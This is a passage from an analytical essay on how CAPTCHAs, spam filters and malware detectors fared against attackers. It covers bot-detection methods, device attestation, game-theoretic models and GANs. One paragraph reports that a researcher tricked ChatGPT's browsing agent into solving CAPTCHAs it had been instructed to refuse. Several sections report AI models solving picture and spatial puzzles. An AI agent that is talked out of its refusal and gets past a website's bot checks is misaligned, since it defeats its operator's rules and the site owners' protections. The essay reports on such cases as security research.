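### When the text CAPTCHA was lost

Judged by separability, text CAPTCHAs failed in stages. By 2005, programs could read single letters as well as people could, and most of the tests that researchers examined had never come close to the 0.01% target. But people were still much better at solving whole puzzles on the best designs until about 2013. After that, more distortion could not restore the gap, because distortion that stopped the best programs would also stop people. Chellapilla and colleagues had predicted in 2005 that fewer puzzles would be easy for people and hard for programs over time, since computers would improve at reading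 and people would not.

The text CAPTCHA failed as a barrier to automated accounts once attackers could buy answers in bulk. That market was well established by 2010, when software still struggled with the best puzzles, so attackers did not need a machine-learning breakthrough to defeat the test in practice.

Even after CAPTCHAs stopped keeping spammers out, solving them still cost money. At $1 per 1,000 answers, the price could deter a spammer who expected to lose each account within 100 messages. With the good program in the table above, the same spammer would break even after about one message, so better software gradually removed this deterrent too. It is hard to say how much harm followed, because websites were adding phone checks and closing suspicious accounts at the same time.

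Throughout, legitimate users had to spend time solving CAPTCHAs, and the time each puzzle took was worth more than an attacker paid for an answer. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, ten seconds on a puzzle is worth nearly 6 cents, more than 50 times what an attacker paid per answer in 2010.

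## From picture puzzles to checks on behaviour and devices

In 2014, when the best programs could already read distorted text, Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which combined a new puzzle with a hidden check on the visitor. The visitor clicked a box labelled "I'm not a robot". According to Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, Google's software then checked things like how the visitor had used the page beforehand and the timing of the click. If anything looked suspicious, the visitor had to pick out all the traffic lights or motorcycles in a grid of street photographs.

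In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) explain that the hidden check turns the browser's characteristics, cookies and browsing history into a reputation score. Someone signed in to a well-established Google account may never see a picture. Other visitors get either nine separate photographs or a single photograph cut into 16 squares. The 16-square grid is harder for a program because it has to work out exactly which squares the object covers.

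Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, has no puzzle of its own. It analyses behaviour in the background and gives the website a score between 0.0 (very suspicious) and 1.0 (very probably a person). Each website's owner chooses a threshold, and owners often show the v2 grid to visitors who score below it.

In 2022 the internet company Cloudflare launched Turnstile, which also spares most visitors a puzzle. IT Brew's *As AI solves CAPTCHAs, what's next?* reports that Turnstile examines mouse movements and browser plugins. Cloudflare also checks how often a device has opened sign-up pages anywhere on its network, much as a large mail provider notices one campaign arriving in many mailboxes.

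### People and programs on the same tests

In 2016, Suphannee Sivakorn and two colleagues used image-recognition software to solve 70.78% of reCAPTCHA's picture grids, at about 19 seconds each. According to *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA v2, a bot could also pass the hidden check behind the checkbox at least 52,000 times a day from a single network address.

Google responded with harder pictures. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) found that ordinary image classifiers now did badly, and suggested that Google was altering the pictures to confuse them. But a program that located objects within a picture still solved 83.25% of the puzzles, in about 20 seconds each.

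In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with the best published results for programs.

| Test | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
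| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |

People and programs attempted different puzzles, and some of the programs' results came from older versions of the tests. People's accuracy on distorted text is the rate at which they agreed on an answer, which rises to between 73% and 93% when capitalisation is ignored.

The checkbox figures measure how often Google accepted the click alone, which it did for 85% of participants at its easiest setting and 71% at its strictest. Its hidden score rated the other 15% to 29%, who were also real people, as suspicious enough to need a picture puzzle.

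These checks put a burden on legitimate users. In a follow-up experiment by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 paid participants gave up before finishing. Those who encountered the CAPTCHAs while filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had agreed only to solve CAPTCHAs. Participants faced ten puzzles in a row, so a single one on a real website would probably drive away a smaller share. Solving time rose with age by about 0.09 seconds a year, so a 70-year-old would need around 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

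People who cannot see the pictures need an alternative, usually a sound recording. An earlier study found that audio CAPTCHAs took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for distorted text. A program called unCaptcha solved reCAPTCHA's audio version 85% of the time in under six seconds. A website can close this route to bots by removing the audio test, but that would shut out blind visitors.

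### Why reused addresses gave bots away

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported a success rate of 100% over whole sessions, in which their program could fail or skip a puzzle and try another until Google accepted it. They trained a freely available image model on about 14,000 labelled pictures of the 13 kinds of object in the grids. The model's first guess was right for only 82.4% of pictures.

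The program passed every session on Google's demonstration page as long as it used a different network address each time. When it kept the same address, it passed about 20 sessions and then got stuck, as Google's system kept giving it puzzles until the researchers stopped the test after nearly 200. The program still recognised pictures as well as before, so the system had probably detected it from the repeated visits from one address.

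Plesner and colleagues also measured how many puzzles a visitor had to solve per session under different conditions.

| Visitor, with a changing network address | Average puzzles | Most puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Program that did not move the cursor | 19.2 | 91 |
| Program that moved the cursor in curves | 8.4 | 58 |
| The same program with a real user's cookies and browsing history | 2.7 | 8 |
| Person with the same cookies and history | 3.5 | 15 |

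The difference between the person and the program was not statistically significant. Each condition covered only 50 to 100 sessions, and only one person took part. Still, the same program needed about a third as many puzzles when it had a real user's history. Plesner told Live Science that many of the safety measures were "more tied to how you solve it" than to whether the answer was right.

By 2026, an attacker no longer had to train a model. Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran two free, general-purpose vision models on a laptop without a dedicated graphics processor. Under strict marking, the models solved 58% of the nine-picture grids and 43.5% of the 16-square grids. But their program got through in 92.6% of 500 live sessions, because Google accepts some imperfect answers and offers another puzzle after a failure. The researchers started each session in a new browser with no history, so the program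 couldn't rely on a good reputation.

Successful sessions took a median of three puzzles and 57 seconds, while most failed sessions reached the researchers' limit of 20 puzzles. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the failures to Google's risk model, which kept rating the visitor as suspicious. But the program also failed more often when it got harder puzzles. It passed 99.5% of sessions that had only nine-picture grids, and about 86% of those where at least half the puzzles were 16-square grids. Google gives harder puzzles to visitors it suspects, so both explanations may be right.

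The laptop program cost almost nothing to run. The same researchers also gave plain-English instructions to Anthropic's Claude, which solved 95.5% of nine-picture grids and 50.5% of 16-square grids. Claude cost an average of $150 per 1,000 puzzles for the first type and $268 for the second, while human solvers charged as little as $1 per 1,000 in 2010. Claude was also so slow that some live sessions expired before it finished.

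### AI agents and new puzzles

AI agents that operate a browser for their users can encounter CAPTCHAs during ordinary tasks. In 2025, Dorian Schultz of the security company SPLX tricked OpenAI's ChatGPT agent into solving several picture and text CAPTCHAs, although it was instructed to refuse. IT Brew reports that the agent needed help to slide a puzzle piece and read some distorted text. Such refusals protect websites only until a user finds a way around them, and an attacker can avoid them by using a downloadable model that does not refuse.

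Ng Chong, who heads a computing centre at United Nations University, built a CAPTCHA solver in 2026 and tested it on the university's websites. The university's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* reports that the solver submitted a contact form protected by Turnstile without triggering a visible test. On another site, it solved reCAPTCHA v2 grids with a vision model running locally, and sometimes passed the checkbox without triggering a grid. It made mistakes and often needed several attempts. The university gives no overall success rate, so the test shows that such a tool can work but not how reliably. The university describes limiting repeated attempts and checking the reputation of network addresses as the most effective remaining defence.

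Researchers have also tried to design puzzles that agents cannot solve. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues found that leading models solved existing puzzles 80% to 100% of the time, including one that asks the visitor to complete a row on a bingo-like grid. They argue that such puzzles are easy for agents because they break down into short steps that the agent can check one at a time. The team designed 27 new types, and the same kinds of agents passed fewer than 10% of these.

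Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *TuringSpace*, point out that several of the new types depend on animation or precisely timed clicks, which an agent cannot follow if it sees the page only as still screenshots. Faster agents that can watch video might therefore solve them without being any better at reasoning. *TuringSpace* avoids this problem with 125 untimed spatial puzzles, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. In November, people solved 94.1% of them and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%.

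That gap is too small to protect a website on its own. Suppose a site sets five of these puzzles and requires four correct answers. If attempts are independent, about 97% of people and 61% of GPT-6 Astra agents would pass. People took an average of 33 seconds per puzzle, so each visitor would spend more than two minutes on the test.

Automatically generated puzzles also supply training material for attackers. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 worked solutions, and its score on fresh puzzles rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (*CaptchaArena*, 2026) raised the same base model's score from 11.4% to 71.7% on 20 more conventional types of puzzle, on which people scored 94.1%. Much of the improvement came from the model submitting answers more often, since before training it had answered only about a fifth of the puzzles.

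A website can also check how a visitor reached the answer. Song, Su and colleagues (*HLL*, June 2026) tested agents on eight types of puzzle, first counting only the answer and then also requiring a plausible sequence of clicks and drags. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best result with the added requirement was 45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. The agents had not practised this check, and an attacker who trains a model to solve puzzles can also train it to move the cursor convincingly.

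Companies that sell CAPTCHAs say that puzzles still work in practice. hCaptcha (2026) claimed in February that it regularly saw attacks fall by 70% to 90% on websites that adopted its enterprise product, but it does not explain how it counted attacks or chose the websites. The company replaces or updates a puzzle when programs begin to solve it more often.

Data like this can show that the attacks a company recognises have become less common on its customers' websites, which is closer to a measure of harm than a laboratory score is. But it leaves out attacks that the company missed and those that moved to other websites. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, if customers tend to buy protection when attacks are unusually heavy. The enterprise product includes hidden checks as well as puzzles, so the puzzles may have caused only part of the fall.

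hCaptcha also describes a weakness in the defence that stopped Plesner's program. Attackers can now send requests through millions of home internet connections, each of which makes only one or a few requests a day. No single address then builds up a suspicious history.

### Asking for a genuine phone

On 22 April 2026, Google announced a way to tie a visit to a physical device. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a wider platform that includes reCAPTCHA and a new QR code challenge. When a visit looks suspicious, the website can display a code for the visitor to scan with a phone. Google says it aims to make automated fraud "economically unviable". Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list the challenge as available in preview from 24 July, with rules that let a website choose which visitors receive it.

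Kushnir (2026), who writes for the competitor Private Captcha, says in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged* that the mobile device must be a recent iPhone or iPad, or a recent Android device with Google Play Services, Google's closed-source software. By his account, the Android check relies on attestation, a cryptographic statement from a device or its maker that the device is genuine and unmodified. A bot can invent a browser's description of itself, but it needs a genuine device or a flaw in the system to produce a valid attestation.

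Attestation does not prove that a person is holding the phone, or that the person is honest. Kushnir points out that a bot operator could aim the cameras of real phones at computer screens, and he says a suitable Android phone costs about $30.

The cost of each scan would depend on how often Google accepts the same phone. Suppose a $30 phone lasts 100 days. At 100 accepted scans a day, 1,000 scans would cost $3 in hardware, not much more than the cheapest human solvers charged in 2010. At three a day, they would cost $100. Few honest people would need more than three scans a day, so a strict limit could deter fraud that earns little per account, but not someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars with one account.

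To enforce such a limit, somebody has to recognise the phone each time it returns. Kushnir objects that this gives Google a record of which device visited which website, even when the owner uses private browsing. United Nations University notes that some forms of attestation, such as Apple's Private Access Tokens, can verify a device without identifying its user. Such a system still has to count requests somewhere, or one phone could be used to get any number of bots through the check.

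Attestation also excludes people whose devices do not qualify. Android Authority's *Google wants you to prove you're human* (2026) says that reCAPTCHA's requirement for a recent version of Play Services is a big problem for users of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android. United Nations University includes Linux users and owners of older or custom-built machines among those affected, and warns that Apple and Google could end up deciding who can use the web without obstacles. Kushnir also objects that the test teaches people to scan codes on unfamiliar websites, a habit fraudsters can exploit.

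Google had already faced similar objections in 2023, when it proposed Web Environment Integrity. Under that proposal, a browser could ask the device to attest that the browser and hardware were genuine, and a website could use the result to decide how to treat the visitor. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed it. Critics feared that device and operating system makers would gain control over access to the web. Google dropped the proposal that year.

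Kushnir considers Fraud Defense the same mechanism as Web Environment Integrity, but in a commercial product and without the public review that stopped the earlier proposal. Web Environment Integrity would have been part of the browser and could have worked silently on any visit, while Fraud Defense's QR code appears only when a website chooses to challenge someone. But a person with an unapproved phone has the same problem under both systems if the website offers no alternative.

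Kushnir prefers proof of work, in which the visitor's device has to complete a small calculation before the website accepts a request. A person making one request needs very little computing, while a bot operator making a million needs a million times as much. Proof of work doesn't require approved hardware, but a calculation hard enough to slow down an attacker's fast computers may take annoyingly long on an old phone.

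Google also began testing hand-gesture checks in June 2026, according to Kaspersky's *AI beat CAPTCHA. What's next?*. The visitor turns on a camera and makes a gesture such as a wave, and the software tracks 21 points on the hand. Google says it deletes the videos after verification and does not link them to a person's identity, according to Help Net Security's *Forget traffic lights, Google's reCAPTCHA may ask for hand gestures*.

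Android Authority reported in July that testers had fooled the check by replacing the camera feed with a stock photograph of someone waving. The report gives no success rate, and Google could change the test before releasing it widely. A bot may not even need the photograph, because a visitor who fails the gesture test gets the old visual and audio puzzles. These help people with disabilities, but programs can already solve them.

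### From human or machine to who is accountable

A website may want to let some programs in. An online shop that blocked every program, for example, would lose sales from customers who buy through AI agents. The shop may also want to block a person who is using stolen cards. Reid Tatoris of Cloudflare told IT Brew that even if language models could imitate human behaviour perfectly, a website could still look at what a visitor was trying to do and block harmful actions by people or programs.

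Google's new platform lets websites set rules for agents. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* explains that an agent would prove its origin cryptographically, using emerging standards such as Web Bot Auth. A shop could then let a verified agent look up prices but apply stricter rules when the agent tries to open a customer's account or make a payment. Cloudflare announced support for signed messages from bots in July 2025, and the security company HUMAN said the same year that it was working with OpenAI on a way to verify ChatGPT's agent.

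An agent's signature shows which company is responsible for it. If one of the company's customers commits fraud, a website can complain to the company or block its agents. The company therefore has a reason to police its customers, as Gmail has to police outgoing mail.

This works only for agents whose operators want websites to recognise them. hCaptcha says that some companies use the same methods as criminals to disguise their agents, and that Amazon sent cease-and-desist letters to Perplexity over its Comet browser. Websites still need another way to judge unsigned visitors, since some may be agents.

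A website can check visitors who have accounts by looking at their past behaviour or asking for a passkey, a cryptographic login credential that they unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. United Nations University points out that a first-time visitor filling in a contact form has no passkey for that website. Requiring an account or an approved phone would keep out many bots, but also people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

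## Why the three contests ended differently

The table compares the seven contests on the four measures of winning.

| Contest | Separability | Attacker's cost per success | Harm delivered | Burden on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based spam filters and rewritten spam | High on ordinary spam, much lower against attackers who could test messages | Probably rose, as spammers used more tricks per message | Filters kept inboxes usable while spam volume grew | Low with a well-trained personal filter |
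| Poisoning of spam filters | Fell sharply in laboratory tests | High for attacks through message text, low for false "not spam" votes | Up to 200,000 messages a day in one alleged case; no reliable total | Severe in tests, but few reported cases |
| Large mail providers | High for bulk spam, much lower for single fraudulent messages | Rose greatly for bulk spam | Little bulk spam, but costly payment fraud | Some lost mail, which is hard to count |
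| Signature scanners and self-changing viruses | Lost once attackers could repack files automatically | Almost nothing for a new file, more to get it running | Few serious outbreaks of the most complex viruses; simpler malware spread further | Slow scans, and warnings about small developers' new software |
| Learned malware detectors | High on stored files, low against a determined attacker | Minutes of computing per file in one laboratory attack | Unknown, because other defences also stop files | False alarms, which limit how strict a detector can be |
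| Distorted-text CAPTCHAs | Lost after about 2013 | As little as $1 per 1,000 answers by 2010 | Large numbers of automated accounts | Several seconds per puzzle, and more failures as distortion increased |
| Picture puzzles and hidden checks | Lost for the puzzles alone; browsing history and reused addresses still expose some bots | Depends mostly on the price of addresses, accounts and phones | Only vendors' figures | Time, tracking and the exclusion of some devices |

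Defenders did best against bulk spam and worst with text CAPTCHAs. Malware scanners fall in between, because attackers can get past almost any single detector but may still fail against a product with several layers. Separability predicts the other columns poorly. Researchers beat word filters, PDF detectors and CAPTCHAs in the laboratory, but the practical consequences differed widely.

### The order of moves

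The three contests may have ended differently because whoever moves last wins. An attacker who can study a fixed detector before sending anything has an advantage, and two formal models cover how a defender can respond.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game. The spammer starts with a message that a naive Bayes filter would block. Every possible change to the message has a cost and an effect on its score. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get the message accepted, and makes them only if

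cost of the changes < gain from getting the message accepted

The defender can do the same calculation. When a message m arrives, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into m, and adds up their probabilities:

probability of m, given that it is spam = sum of the probabilities of all original spam messages that the spammer would send as m

A filter designed on the assumption that spammers act rationally treats a message as more suspicious if only a few well-chosen words make it look innocent. It also treats a message that looks like spam as less suspicious if a spammer could easily have disguised it, because a rational spammer would have done so.

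Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary spam filter with one that anticipated the spammer's attack, using 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before any attack, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. The filter that anticipated the attack missed 93. It rejected no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter rejected two. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the filter that anticipated the attack missed 164.

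These results depend on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and gains, the spammer knows the filter's word scores, and the training data is clean. They also assume that the spammer believes the defender has not anticipated the attack, which in effect gives the defender the last move.

Dalvi and colleagues then let both sides keep adapting, but simplified the contest by having the spammer always treat the filter as naive Bayes. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, a point at which neither could gain by changing only its own strategy. Instead, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. When the spammer used an innocent word heavily, the filter began to treat it as a sign of spam, so the spammer dropped it. The word's score then recovered, and the spammer could use it again. The rotation of tricks that researchers suspected at Hotmail would work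 in much the same way.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, gave the attacker the last move. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice, and a follower sees it and replies. Here the leader is the filter's designer and the follower is the sender, who changes messages to minimise

sender's cost = losses from high spam scores + r × size of the changes

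where r sets how expensive changes are. The designer chooses the filter that will perform best after the sender's best reply to it. If several replies are equally good for the sender, the designer plans for the one that hurts the filter most.

The two sides' interests conflict in this model, but a loss for one is not necessarily a gain for the other. A fraudster who wants to exploit stolen account details gains nothing when a provider loses a legitimate email. Designing a filter for an opponent who only wants to cause damage may therefore be too pessimistic. The model still assumes that the sender sees the whole filter and responds rationally.

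Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old email from four collections and tested them on later mail. One version of their filter did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard method, in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Its advantage was slight on a collection covering about three months, probably because the training and test mail were similar. The experiment shows that the method handled changing mail better, but it doesn't test how senders respond to a filter, as the model describes, because the people who wrote the test messages had never seen these filters.

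Both models are forms of proactive defence. In the reactive contest that Biggio and Roli describe, the designer waits for a new attack, studies it and develops a countermeasure. A proactive designer simulates likely attacks and prepares for them before release. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not account for unknown or changing features of the attacker, but they still expect it to slow the contest, because attackers need more time, skill and resources to find each new weakness. Preparing for the wrong attack may achieve little, as happened with the retrained PDF detectors.

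In practice, moving last helps only if the other side cannot adapt in time. Suppose a spammer tailors a million messages to get past a provider's current filter and sends them evenly over ten hours. If the provider learns to block them after half an hour, 95% of them arrive too late to benefit from the tailoring. But if a fraudster sends only one message, the provider has no chance to adapt before it arrives. An attacker who makes a new file for each victim stays ahead of signature scanners in the same way.

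CAPTCHAs do not fit this explanation, because websites could change their puzzles whenever they liked and still could not keep out paid workers.

### What each side can see and learn

A large mail provider can compare messages across millions of mailboxes, while a spammer sees only the results from a few test accounts. Malware authors can test files privately against commercial scanners, and the antivirus company may not see a file until it reaches a customer. This difference may help explain why providers did better against bulk spam than scanners did against new malware.

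Li and colleagues surveyed attacks on malware detectors and found that an attacker who develops evasive files on a copy of a detector needs to know which features the original uses. They recommend keeping those features secret, for example by choosing them at random. Similarly, defenders often need to know which changes an attacker can make in order to build an effective defence.

Secrecy has limits, though. Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker with no access to a detector's internal workings knows what it is for and roughly what it examines. That helps the attacker decide what to change, since adding code that never runs will not fool a detector that only watches a program's behaviour. A spammer who votes "not spam" on their own messages needs to know even less about the filter. Hiding how a CAPTCHA worked could not have stopped a hired worker, who needed only the picture.

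Defenders also need to find out whether their decisions were right. Users often report spam soon after it arrives, although attackers can corrupt the reports. An analyst can usually find out what a captured file does by running it. But when a website accepts a CAPTCHA answer, its operators don't learn who typed it, though they may find out later if the new account starts sending spam.

The quality of these labels matches the results fairly well, but signature scanners are an exception. A captured virus gave an antivirus company an almost perfect label, but that label was of little use once every victim received a different file. Reliable labels help only if the next attack resembles the last in a way the detector can recognise.

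### What an attacker cannot cheaply change

Detectors' use of signals that are hard to fake probably explains more of the table than any other single cause. An attacker can easily add innocent words or change a file's contents, but building up an established domain or a long-used Google account takes time, and a seller may need weeks to arrange a new bank account. Mail providers gained a large advantage when they began to judge senders by reputation, and antivirus companies made newly generated files less useful to attackers by checking how widely each one had spread. In tests of reCAPTCHA, a program with a real user's browsing history faced far fewer puzzles.

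However, attackers can steal these signals, as Stuxnet's makers did with signing keys. They can also reuse a genuine signal, such as an approved phone, to spread its cost over many uses, unless the defender recognises it each time.

Spammers and malware writers also have to preserve whatever makes an attack worthwhile, such as the link in an advertisement or the encryption in ransomware. But a bot that solves a text CAPTCHA needs only the right answer, which is the same whether a person or a program typed it. Text CAPTCHAs judged visitors by that answer, which helps explain why they did so badly.

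But content an attack needs reveals the attack only if legitimate items rarely contain the same content. A message saying that a supplier has changed bank accounts, for example, may be true. The PDF detector that used only features attackers could not remove had the same problem, and was far too inaccurate on ordinary files.

### False positives and human ability

Users tolerate very few false positives from spam filters and malware scanners. CAPTCHAs can wrongly reject people much more often, because a person who fails can try another puzzle. Tolerance for false positives doesn't explain how the three contests ended, since it should have made CAPTCHAs the most successful.

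The low tolerance for false alarms partly explains the trouble with learned malware detectors, which are hard to strengthen without adding false alarms. Mail filters have an advantage over malware detectors and CAPTCHAs because they can put a doubtful message in a spam folder, where the recipient can still find it. A malware scanner can also quarantine a file, but a program may need that file to run.

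CAPTCHAs must also be solvable by ordinary people, a limit that does not apply to the other detectors. A spam filter, for example, can use evidence that no recipient sees, such as how many other people received the same message.

Text CAPTCHAs failed in practice while people could still solve the best puzzles and programs could not. Attackers were buying answers in bulk from human solvers, and websites could not tell whether the person solving a puzzle was the one who wanted the account.

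### When an attack stops paying

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, their study of the Storm botnet, compare spam with advertising by post. Posting a million letters might cost $250,000 and bring in 21,500 responses, at about $12 each. Email is so cheap to send that spammers can profit from a response rate thousands of times lower. A spam campaign makes money if

messages sent × share delivered × response rate × value per response > cost of sending

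The share delivered is the fraction of spam that reaches inboxes, and the response rate applies only to those messages. Raising a filter's detection rate from 99% to 99.9% reduces the share delivered from 1% to 0.1%. If nothing else changes, the spammer's revenue falls to a tenth of what it was.

Suppose a spammer sends 100 million messages at $80 per million, one in 5,000 recipients buys something, and each sale earns the spammer $50.

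| | 99% detected | 99.9% detected |
|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Sales | 200 | 20 |
| Revenue | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of sending | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Result | $2,000 profit | $7,000 loss |

The campaign breaks even at a detection rate of 99.2%. Above that rate, sending more messages only increases the loss, because costs rise along with revenue. Below it, sending more increases the profit, so better filters can lead to more spam until they make it unprofitable. The break-even point also depends on the spammer's costs. A spammer who owns a botnet and sends messages at a tenth of the price would still make a $200 profit at 99.9%.

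Targeted fraud has very different economics. Suppose a tailored message costs $1, and one in 100 recipients sends the fraudster $50,000. Each delivered message is then worth $500 on average, so a filter would have to catch more than 99.8% of them to make the fraud unprofitable. Providers reach such rates on bulk spam by recognising campaigns and suspicious senders, but a single message from a supplier's real account may show neither sign. Raising the catch rate for these messages from 50% to 55% would reduce the fraudster's average revenue per message sent by only a tenth, from $250 to $225.

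An attacker who fails a CAPTCHA can usually try again. A puzzle that cuts a program's success rate to a tenth therefore makes each account about ten times as expensive to open, but does not reduce the number of accounts an attacker can open. The attacker can also pay people to solve the puzzles, so a solution need not cost more than they charge, however hard the puzzle is for software.

### When both sides invest more

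In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more.

One of their models concerns flaws in software. Each side finds flaws at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can therefore use only those that the defender has missed:

expected usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × (1 − share of all flaws the defender finds)

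When both sides invest more in finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides find the same number. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. The number falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and to zero when each finds all ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

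- A full defensive effort at any one point stops the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point in this way.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails only if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably does not meet the condition about covering every point. Defensive missiles sometimes miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with enough of them to block every path, partly because they would interfere with one another. If each side fires twice as many missiles, about twice as many attacking missiles reach the ship.

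Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing for future work and do not model spam filters or CAPTCHAs, but their conditions help explain why the three contests ended differently. A content filter that misses a fixed share of spam is like missile defence. If spammers send twice as many messages and the provider doubles its capacity to check them, twice as many get through. The provider cannot prepare for every possible wording. Defenders can more realistically cover every point of attack when attackers depend on something scarce, such as a bank that will process payments for counterfeit goods. Complaints to the card networks did the most damage to sellers of counterfeit software, where the complaints covered every sales programme.

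A text CAPTCHA fails even the condition that a defender's full effort stops an attack at one point, because the website has to admit people who solve the puzzle, including those the attacker has hired.

More powerful tools may also change how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender benefits if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, because the attacker then finds fewer that the defender hasn't fixed. A detector would benefit less if its attackers can keep inventing new messages or files.

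### Whether the harm moved elsewhere

Garfinkel and Dafoe also give the example of a border wall. A wall that covers only half the border gives much less than half the protection, because attackers go around it. Better spam filters might similarly have sent criminals to other channels without reducing the total harm.

In 2008, Kanich and colleagues thought that repeated adaptation had changed how spammers sent their messages without significantly changing the spam problem. Blacklists had pushed spammers towards botnets, and content filters had led them to vary their messages and send more of them. By one estimate, spammers were sending more than 120 billion messages a day.

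The amount of spam sent does not show how many people still saw it, but blocking spam is expensive even if nobody sees it. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised earned about $200 million worldwide. Reiley and Rao (2012), in the working-paper version of *The Economics of Spam*, add that large providers can fight spam more cheaply per user, which helped concentrate email among a few companies. Defenders could therefore reduce the harm from spam and still leave firms and consumers worse off than if nobody had sent it.

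There is some evidence that sellers moved to other channels. *Why email spam is on the decline* (Mitchell, 2013) reported Kaspersky's estimate that attracting one click cost about $4.45 through spam and 10 cents through a Facebook advertisement. Kaspersky said that sellers of fake luxury goods and similar products were switching to social networks. It had found some online stores advertising on Facebook from network addresses previously linked to spam.

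Cheap advertising may have contributed to this move as much as filters did. Even if filters had let through ten times as many messages, and readers had clicked at the same rate, a click from spam would still have cost about 45 cents, more than four times the Facebook price. Kaspersky's examples also concern shops, so they are little evidence of where the people who sent the spam went.

It is even harder to tell whether spam filtering led to more payment fraud. US losses from business email compromise in 2025 were about 15 times Rao and Reiley's estimate of annual spam revenue, but the two crimes need different skills. Fraud might also have grown without better filters, as businesses moved more of their payments online. To show that filters pushed criminals from spam into fraud, researchers would need to follow particular groups as they changed methods, or find that fraud increased most among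 attackers whose spam no longer made money.

CAPTCHAs provide clearer evidence of displacement, although in this case the work of solving the puzzles moved from software to paid workers. The resulting accounts could do just as much harm.

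## AI generators adapted against AI detectors

In the older contests, people did most of the adapting, for example by rewording spam or building mutation engines. When the generator and the detector are both neural networks, a training program can adjust each in response to the other many thousands of times without human help.

### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into items such as images, and the detector estimates the probability that an item is real. Training alternates between adjusting the detector to separate real items from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that the detector makes more mistakes.

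If the detector sees equal numbers of real and generated items, the best estimate it can give for an item x is

p_data(x) ÷ (p_data(x) + p_generator(x))

where p_data(x) is how common x is among real items and p_generator(x) is how common it is among generated ones. The formula follows from how training scores the detector. An estimate of y earns log y if the item is real and log(1 − y) if it is generated, so the average score for x is p_data log y + p_generator log(1 − y). That average is highest where its slope, p_data ÷ y − p_generator ÷ (1 − y), equals zero. Solving for y gives the formula.

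If one kind of picture makes up 3% of the real images and 1% of the generated ones, the best estimate of the probability that such a picture is real is 0.75. The generator can then fool the detector more often by producing more pictures of that kind. Once it produces every kind of picture exactly as often as it occurs in the real data, the best estimate is 1/2 for all of them. A better detector would not help then, because nothing in the images distinguishes the two classes.

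The generator improves quickly because training uses the detector's gradient, which measures how much a small change to each adjustable number in the generator would raise or lower the detector's estimate. The spammers Lowd and Meek simulated learned only whether each message passed, so they had to try words one at a time.

Early in training, the detector can reject the generator's crude images with near certainty, which leaves the generator almost no gradient to learn from. To fix this, Goodfellow and colleagues had the generator maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D), where D is the detector's estimate of the probability that a generated image is real. When D is 0.001, this makes the gradient about 1,000 times as large. An attacker with access to a detector's internal workings can therefore learn from it even when it rejects almost every attempt.

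The proof that the generator ends up matching the real data assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a detector that reaches its best at every step, so it doesn't guarantee this result for real networks. A generator that trains too long against an outdated detector may produce the same few images over and over, which get past that detector but lack the real data's variety. A GAN's developer also wants the generator to succeed, so GANs show how much a generator can gain from a detector's feedback, but not what happens when the detector's owner is trying to block the generator's output.

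### A limit on detecting AI-written text

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots its catch rate against its false-positive rate. For AI-written text, this is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

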